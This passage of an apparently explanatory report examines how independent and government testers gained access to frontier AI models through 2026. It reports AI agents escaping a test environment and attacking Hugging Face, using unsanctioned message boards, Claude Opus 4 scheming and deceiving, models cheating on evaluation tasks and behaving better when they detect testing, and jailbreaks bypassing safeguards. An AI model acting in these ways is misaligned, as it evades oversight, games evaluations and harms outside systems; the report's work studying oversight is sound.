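METR acknowledged that it had assumed these statements were true without verifying them. That seriously limits a conclusion that depended on them. Specific written assurances are still better than silence, because a leak or a later inquiry could show that one was false.

Access also affected what METR studied. METR did not examine whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing answer might have required much deeper collaboration with the company. It also left out misuse and weapons. It did study two dangers: that the model could greatly speed up AI research, and that it could copy itself and survive without human help. On both, METR judged the release a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, which gave OpenAI no particular reason to change anything.

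### METR's investigation of OpenAI in August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR staff members did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who was under contract to METR. The pledges did not cover this kind of investigation, since no public release was involved. The investigation still provides the most detailed public record of the terms on which a large developer has given outsiders access.

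The terms below come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title.

| Question | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators? | OpenAI |
| Who paid? | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models |
| What was the scope? | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, between 26 June and 13 July |
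| What access did they have? | Six days on OpenAI's premises, conversations with staff, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning |
| Who controlled publication? | The investigators wrote their own report, but OpenAI could redact it |

The agreement excluded two things that OpenAI had described in a conference presentation. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators were also not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. METR could therefore explain much of what the agents did in one week, but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

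Access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned for two days on site at the end of July. METR raised questions in its first draft about how the company had put together the data, and OpenAI invited the team back for two more days. In a second draft, METR pointed out that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team again and supplied a broader set of transcripts. METR thought the extra data greatly strengthened the report. Outsiders evidently have some leverage when they say plainly in a draft what is missing, at least if the company wants a credible report. But OpenAI could have declined either time, and METR could not have forced it to agree.

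The investigators could not query the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI had shut down and restricted after the incident. According to METR, OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the episode with small changes to find out what had caused it.

The team also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts because there was so much material. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. METR gave an example in which this kind of analysis played down an agent's plainly malicious behaviour, though it found no sign that the analysing model had done so on purpose. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack raises doubts about its independence as an analyst.

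On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the outside investigators published a separate 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI had drawn on the outside investigation for its report but had not shown the report to the investigators before publication, and that checking its claims was outside their remit. METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

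Readers disagreed about how much this was worth. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report argued against calling it independent at all, because OpenAI could redact text, refuse future access or leave METR out of the next investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. Others were glad that the public had more than OpenAI's own version, and one pointed to the two return visits.

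The commenter is right that OpenAI could have done all of these things. But "not independent in any sense" seems too strong for a long, unpaid and unflattering report that lists its own gaps. METR's statement about redactions is also a safeguard, because staff who saw the full text staked their reputations on it, but it covers only what OpenAI showed them. The scope agreement probably limited what the public learned more than the redactions did.

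### The dismissals of October 2026

An outside investigator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes the two sides' conflicting public accounts.

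OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details of the violations.

Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage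 staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have legitimate secrets that an employee should not share even with a trusted evaluator, and OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. Korbak's account covers only his own case and what someone told him.

The effect on outside testing may be much the same whichever account is true. Suppose an engineer at Fenwick, the invented company, knows that the virologists are testing the wrong version of the model. If colleagues have recently lost their jobs in a dispute over talking to outsiders, the engineer may well check with a lawyer before mentioning it, or not mention it at all. The virologists would then learn less, even though their contract had not changed.

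OpenAI kept working with METR, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Whether companies acted on what outsiders found

Case reports seldom trace what a company did afterwards. Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to trace this systematically in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

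Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers narrowed them to 211 adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

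They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They also documented an effect on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on. A company would count as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly, or if it announced the fix without mentioning who found the flaw. It might do so because it didn't want to advertise a weakness or because it had found the same problem itself. The share of findings that led to a fix is therefore probably higher than 14%, but the study gives no way to estimate how much higher.

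The collection also includes work by outsiders whom no company invited. A developer may respond differently to a contractor it speaks with every day than to an academic paper about a model it released last year. Finding out whether company-arranged tests in particular lead to changes would therefore require comparing the two kinds of work.

The public cannot confirm that companies acted on most of the serious problems outsiders reported. The 2023 pledges did not require companies to answer their testers. Requiring companies to reply in writing to each significant finding, even if only to disagree, would cost little compared with the testing itself. The Belfer Center study recommends formal mechanisms of this kind, with verification and follow-up.

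Outside work probably made a difference in other cases besides the chemistry experts' work on GPT-4. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic kept working on the model and said that the problem was largely fixed in the released version.

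Anthropic published this warning, which is about as clear as any an outside tester can give. But the warning may not have caused the change, because Anthropic said it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and might have dealt with the problem anyway. The reassurance about the released version also came from Anthropic, not Apollo.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents in March 2026 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This gave Anthropic specific flaws to fix, and METR probably could not have found them by testing a model from outside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company extended the relationship in October, when it began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments.

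### Which tests become public

Each of these cases is known only because someone allowed it to be disclosed. METR published its 2025 evaluation with OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic chose to publish Apollo's advice. An alarming result that a company kept quiet would not appear in the public record, and readers would have no way to know about it.

The known cases are biased against the companies as well as in their favour. The public heard about the hurried testing of GPT-4o and the shorter testing times of 2025 because people complained to reporters, and people rarely contact reporters about a test that went well. The known cases are therefore a mixture of tests that a company was willing to have described and tests that upset someone enough to leak. An ordinary, competent test that found little would probably appear only as a line in a system card. This makes the known cases a poor basis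 for estimating how often outside testing is good or bad.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Companies had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, and different developers often used the same ones. Some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate, and a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the field's funding. The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some ties.

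When only a few groups do the testing, each company's goodwill matters more to them. A group that loses access to one of three or four leading developers loses a large part of its work, even if it never charges a fee. METR refuses payment, which avoids the simplest conflict of interest but not this one. Having so few testers may also help, because an evaluator that has worked with several developers can tell when one is unusually secretive.

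The companies are also the only ones who can report some events. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Thorsten Holz credited the companies in the journal Science for disclosing this, but pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack was a partial exception, but it required OpenAI's permission.

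### How much the tests could measure

Doubts about the testers' independence have come with doubts about the tests themselves. When TIME interviewed Barnes, she and many other researchers feared that the plan to test models for danger relied on tests that did not yet exist. Both doubts remained in September 2026, when NPR reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

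By then, some questions about independence concerned more than evaluators' ties to the companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics attacked several evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe. A tester with no financial tie to OpenAI can still have a view about AI that affects what it looks for. This worry differs from that of 2023 and is in one respect its opposite, since critics of the pledges feared that testers would be too easy on the companies.

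METR's own measurements show how quickly the scientific problem has grown. One of its main measures is a model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Models sometimes cheat on these tasks, for example by finding the hidden answer, and METR normally counts a successful cheat as a failure. In 2025 this rule made a modest difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose estimated time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes under the rule and 3 hours 50 minutes if cheating counted as success.

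When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The normal scoring rule gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Excluding attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

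Evaluators also worry about models that behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described how hard it is to work out how such a model would act when no one is watching. More time and deeper access would probably help, and both depend on the company.

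## What access governments got to unreleased models

The 2023 pledges gave government officials no right to see a model. In commitment 2, the companies agreed only to work towards sharing information on risks with governments. Officials in Washington and London have since examined a number of models before release, in each case because the developer let them. METR, too, could investigate OpenAI only on OpenAI's terms, but a government can pass laws instead of relying on a company's goodwill.

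Governments can be involved in testing in four ways that are easy to confuse.

- **A duty to report results.** The company must tell officials what its tests found, but officials don't see the model.
- **An invitation to test.** The company lets officials examine a model, and can change its mind.
- **A right to test.** Officials can demand the model even if the company objects.
- **A power to stop release.** Officials can keep a model off the market or take it off.

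The table sorts the main American and British arrangements. It has no column for a right to test because none of them created one.

| Arrangement | Duty to report results | Testing before release | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pledges | None | None by government | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Yes, for the largest models | None by government | None |
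| British summit of November 2023 | None | By invitation | None |
| US institute's agreements, from August 2024 | None | By invitation | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | None | By invitation, for up to 30 days | None |
| Export-control order to Anthropic (June 2026) | None | None | Used against two models already released |

### The duty to report under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their pledges. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president some control over industry for national defence. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and how their models performed in red-teaming.

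NIST was to write guidance on that red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-copying. Commitment 1 already covered most of these topics. The order made disclosure to officials compulsory, but did not require disclosure to the public.

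This would have mattered in the version of the Fenwick case where the invented company published a reassuring paragraph despite its virologists' alarming findings. If the model had been large enough, Fenwick would have had to send the virologists' results to the Commerce Department, where an official could have compared them with the paragraph.

The official would still have relied on Fenwick's own account. The reporting duty gave the department no right to try the model or delay its launch. Fenwick might also have avoided having results to report by never hiring the virologists, because the interim rule covered only red-teaming that a company "has conducted".

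The duty applied to few models, if any. Until the government set a different threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold. The order was evidently aimed at the next generation of models.

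The order also required the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological and chemical threats. That could have given the government some expertise of its own, which independent testers need to test well. But officials would still have needed a developer's permission to use the tools on an unreleased model.

President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then, companies could have been subject to the reporting duty for a little under a year. Nobody had to publish the reports, so outsiders cannot judge how candid the companies were.

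### What Britain was promised

Britain had started asking for access before the pledges. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Under that wording, the companies could arguably have given only priority access to models already on sale.

The promise became more specific at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Sunak said that governments and leading developers had agreed to work together on testing new models before release, and his government set up an AI Safety Institute to do Britain's share of the testing. The agreement was not legally binding. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, questions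 that nobody had settled at the summit.

Politico reported in April 2024, in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball*, that most leading developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without giving such access, and Anthropic had launched its latest in March. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to satisfy every country separately and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

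Clegg had a point, because a developer can't give each of thirty governments a month with every model. But the company was choosing which government would examine it, much as Fenwick chose its virologists.

The April report seems to describe a slow start rather than a lasting refusal, at least for Anthropic, because in June 2024 the company said it had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute for testing before release. The promise had no deadline or penalty. After seven months it had led one company to give one government access, and that company could have withheld access the next time.

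Early on, the institute was also careful about what it told the public. In May 2024 it published test results for five leading models but identified them only by colour, so readers could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards. All five models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

### The American institute's agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. According to the Congressional Research Service, the institute was to get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It was also to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Wang and colleagues gave both companies credit for these agreements in their scorecard.

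The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Even so, in November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint account of their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American institute found that, in most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards it tested.

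The joint account is better evidence than most system cards, because the testers reported an unfavourable result in their own words. But Anthropic had released the model about four weeks earlier, so the account came too late for anyone deciding whether to start using it. The institutes had no power to delay the release. They published a second joint account, on OpenAI's o1, in December.

Testing by invitation can lead to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access to the product had helped the institute understand the system, but it did this work on the released version. Casper and his colleagues could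 not find a documented response like this for most of the findings they traced.

By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Many people expected it to turn from safety to speeding up American AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presented them as expanded collaborations with leading American laboratories. The government had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's AI plans. CAISI now had agreements with five companies, but not with Meta or Amazon.

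CAISI takes no fee from the companies, so it avoids the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, but it is vulnerable to political pressure. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days as its director before officials reportedly pushed him out. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out a new executive order.

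The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defended publication that month, partly because later researchers can build on open findings. It also praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. That work may be useful, but a government tester that is independent of the companies can still have its own interest in which results people see.

### A government report that never came out

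NIST had already withheld findings of its own. In October 2024 it ran a two-day red-teaming exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Participants attacked several companies' products, including a version of Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal information or producing misinformation.

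NIST wrote a report on the exercise but did not publish it. The public learned of this in August 2025 from Will Knight's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* in Wired. People familiar with the matter told Knight that NIST had held back this report and several other AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The exercise took place under Biden, and the report could have come out before he left office, but neither administration published it.

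These models had already been released, so the exercise provides little evidence about access. It does weaken a common assumption in the 2023 criticism that government testers would be open with the public. A company's confidentiality agreement was apparently not what prevented publication in this case. A law giving officials the right to test models would have helped readers here only if it also required NIST to publish.

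### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a new three-step arrangement for testing advanced models.

First, officials develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and similar tasks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it, and the order calls these "covered frontier models". The director must consult several other officials on this decision, but the order does not name NIST, which houses CAISI, among them.

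Second, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and security rules apply.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The order does not define who qualifies as a trusted partner.

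All of this is voluntary for the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. If officials examine a model for a month and conclude that it is too dangerous to release, the order gives them no way to stop the company from releasing it.

Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the scheme is voluntary except that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. This seems right, because the order instructs the agency to assess AI models and does not require companies' consent. But it doesn't oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model. Without a company's invitation, the agency could presumably test the product after release, as any customer can.

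Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that allowed only a week would still comply with the wording. Even thirty days might be too short, given what METR and one of GPT-4's testers had said about short deadlines. Government testers may have larger teams and better tools, but outsiders can't check whether they do. The Congressional Research Service lists the short review as one of the order's possible gaps, along with a narrow definition of covered models and the possibility that developers will decline to take part.

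The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, while commitment 1 also named biological weapons, self-copying and bias. If Fenwick's model is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking, it does not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still examine it if Fenwick had signed a separate agreement.

### The power to cut off a model

On 12 June 2026, ten days after signing the order, the administration stopped access to two models by a different route. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to the company, ordered it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

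The department relied on export-control law, which governs who may receive sensitive technology. The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which later sued over the secrecy of the new testing scheme, describes the episode in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the result was a worldwide suspension. The department later allowed an undisclosed set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. The memorandum is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but news outlets had already reported the main events.

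In practice, the American government can use export controls to stop a model, at least for a while. But the critics in 2023 wanted officials to examine a model before deciding whether to stop it. Export controls do not depend on a test, and they gave the Commerce Department no right to examine Anthropic's next model.

The episode also makes it harder to say how voluntary the new testing scheme is. A developer that knows officials can switch off its product in ninety minutes may be less willing to decline their invitation. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, wrote for Protect Democracy that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. The text of the order does not support a claim that strong, since section 3(c) rules out licensing, but after what happened in June, the companies may see the situation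 in much the same way.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The order directed officials to design a "voluntary framework" for how developers would take part. A White House official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, staff went through it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details.

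What the public knows comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality.
- It excludes open models, the ones anyone can download.
- During the review, access for employees would be limited, and the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.
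- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to send models as close to release as possible. Doing so would largely address Ee and O'Brien's worry about tests on early versions. The limit on employees' access might help with another problem, which is that OpenAI's outside testers had finished only after staff were using a model widely. Whether it helps depends on how strict the limit is, which the sources did not make clear.

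Leaving out open models is harder to understand on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall one after release. The administration presumably excluded them to avoid burdening American open models while Chinese ones are advancing.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies also helped write the 2023 pledges, but anyone could read those and argue about what "independent" meant.

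The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, Protect Democracy had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and gone to court. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

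Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarises the government's letter of 30 October in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government could legally withhold it.

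The 28 messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the arrangement is evidently in use. They do not show whether officials tested those models thoroughly or what the officials found.

### The argument over secrecy

The government's case for secrecy is most convincing for the tests themselves. If the questions became public, developers could train their models on them, on purpose or by accident, and the scores would mean little. A hostile state might also learn from a published threshold which hacking abilities American agencies consider decisive. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and officials may still share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

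The October letter gave several grounds for withholding the rest. It claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It treated the names of trusted partners as confidential business information because officials had derived them from companies' customer lists. It also cited the privacy of presidential advice and a law that protects shared cybersecurity information. The case for withholding partners' names has some merit, since a list of organisations holding the most capable hacking models would interest thieves.

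The reason for keeping the framework's general rules secret is less clear. In August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the rules being unclassified did not oblige the administration to "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy cited this remark to argue that the document was not classified. In October the government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information. Officials may have classified it in between, or the first official may have been imprecise. The reported contents, such as secure storage and access logs, do not look like secrets that would help a hacker, though the seven pages may contain more than the sources disclosed.

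Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public cannot scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, because the framework and the government's evaluations are secret. She said outsiders would not know if a company were building something harmful. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that seldom agrees with AI Now about regulation, similarly complained that people outside the process must take the word of the White House and the companies. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, counted more than two dozen organisations from the left and right that had asked for the framework to be published.

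Ibrahim's objection concerns the main thing public testing was supposed to add in 2023. Fazelpour and colleagues' warning about tests that outsiders cannot judge applies just as much when the NSA designs them. The agency has less reason than Fenwick to want a good score, so it is probably less likely to make the test too easy, but outsiders would be no more able to spot an honest mistake.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu was more concerned with how government divides the work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she pointed out that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody with the right expertise can catch errors. She proposed that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for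 trusted partners. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

This would keep the questions secret while letting a second group of experts check them, so it answers the best argument for secrecy. The centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI companies for funding. But several of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers. The public would also still have to trust a process it could not see, unless the assessors could publish at least a summary of their conclusions.

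Liu's proposal leaves the scheme voluntary. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

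## How other schemes select, pay and protect outside testers

Most later schemes for outside testing let the company choose its tester, as the 2023 pledges did. But some restrict whom the company may choose, how it may pay the tester and how much of the tester's report it may remove.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". Eleven days earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, had published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law from the same year, sets out what the largest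 developers must disclose.

| | Selection | Pay | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pledges | Company, by implication | Not mentioned | Company, within five risk areas | No minimum | Company, with an exception for dangerous capabilities |
| White House accord | Company | Not mentioned | Whether the company's own controls work as intended | Not specified | Auditor reports to a board committee |
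| AI Evaluator Forum conditions | Company, from organisations it neither owns nor governs | Company may pay, but not according to the findings | Models, serious incidents and company practices | Equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Evaluator, after limited redaction |
| EU code | Company, from "adequately qualified" evaluators | Evaluators must be "independent" | The systemic risks the code covers | Adequate for the evaluation | Results go to the EU's AI Office |
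| SB 53 | Company, if it uses any | Not covered | Company | Company | Company discloses how far outsiders took part |

### The accord of September 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. Amazon and Microsoft signed the pledges but not the accord.

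The two-page document asks each company for four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes clause by clause. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. The company must also partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

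The accord improves on the 2023 pledges, which applied testing only to public releases, by also covering models that are still in training. It also has the auditor report to part of the board. In 2023 the companies did not promise to tell senior staff what a red team had found.

But the audit covers the company's controls, and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. Suppose Fenwick, the invented company, sets its monitor to read one in every hundred of its agents' actions. An auditor could confirm that it does, and Fenwick would have met the requirement without anyone asking whether one in a hundred is enough. The job is also quite different from the virologists' week of red-teaming, because the auditor would not have to attack the model. The signatories say the four layers will give the public confidence, but they did not promise to publish what the auditors report.

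The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, and that the White House published them on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance.

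A promise to hire an auditor by a given day is easier to check than anything about testers in the 2023 pledges. However, a signed contract is enough to keep it, since there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It is also a little odd that the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. They might usefully help write those standards, but they would then be judging their own work.

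Avani Desai describes a similar case in *Schellman CEO* (Fortune, 2026), in which an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, issues a favourable report, and turns out to have helped design the controls under review. She objects mainly that the accord does not define who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

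Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as Fortune discloses above her article. Strict accreditation rules would probably help Schellman compete with small research groups that have never sought accreditation. Her account of the wording is still right. Raji and colleagues, who were not selling audits, had also found that an official body accredits the auditors in every scheme they compared where the inspected business chooses its own auditor.

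The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but did not say who would sit on it. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, much as the Biden administration had called its pledges a first step.

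### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to hosting embedded evaluators. The arrangement addresses a complaint that was rare in 2023, when most people assumed that testing should focus on a finished model shortly before its release.

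Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version is insufficient, and that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because the problem arose much earlier in development.

- Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
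- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model. An outsider who sees only the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover all of its uses, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.
- Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research (2026) had argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access for this reason, including to a model's internals.

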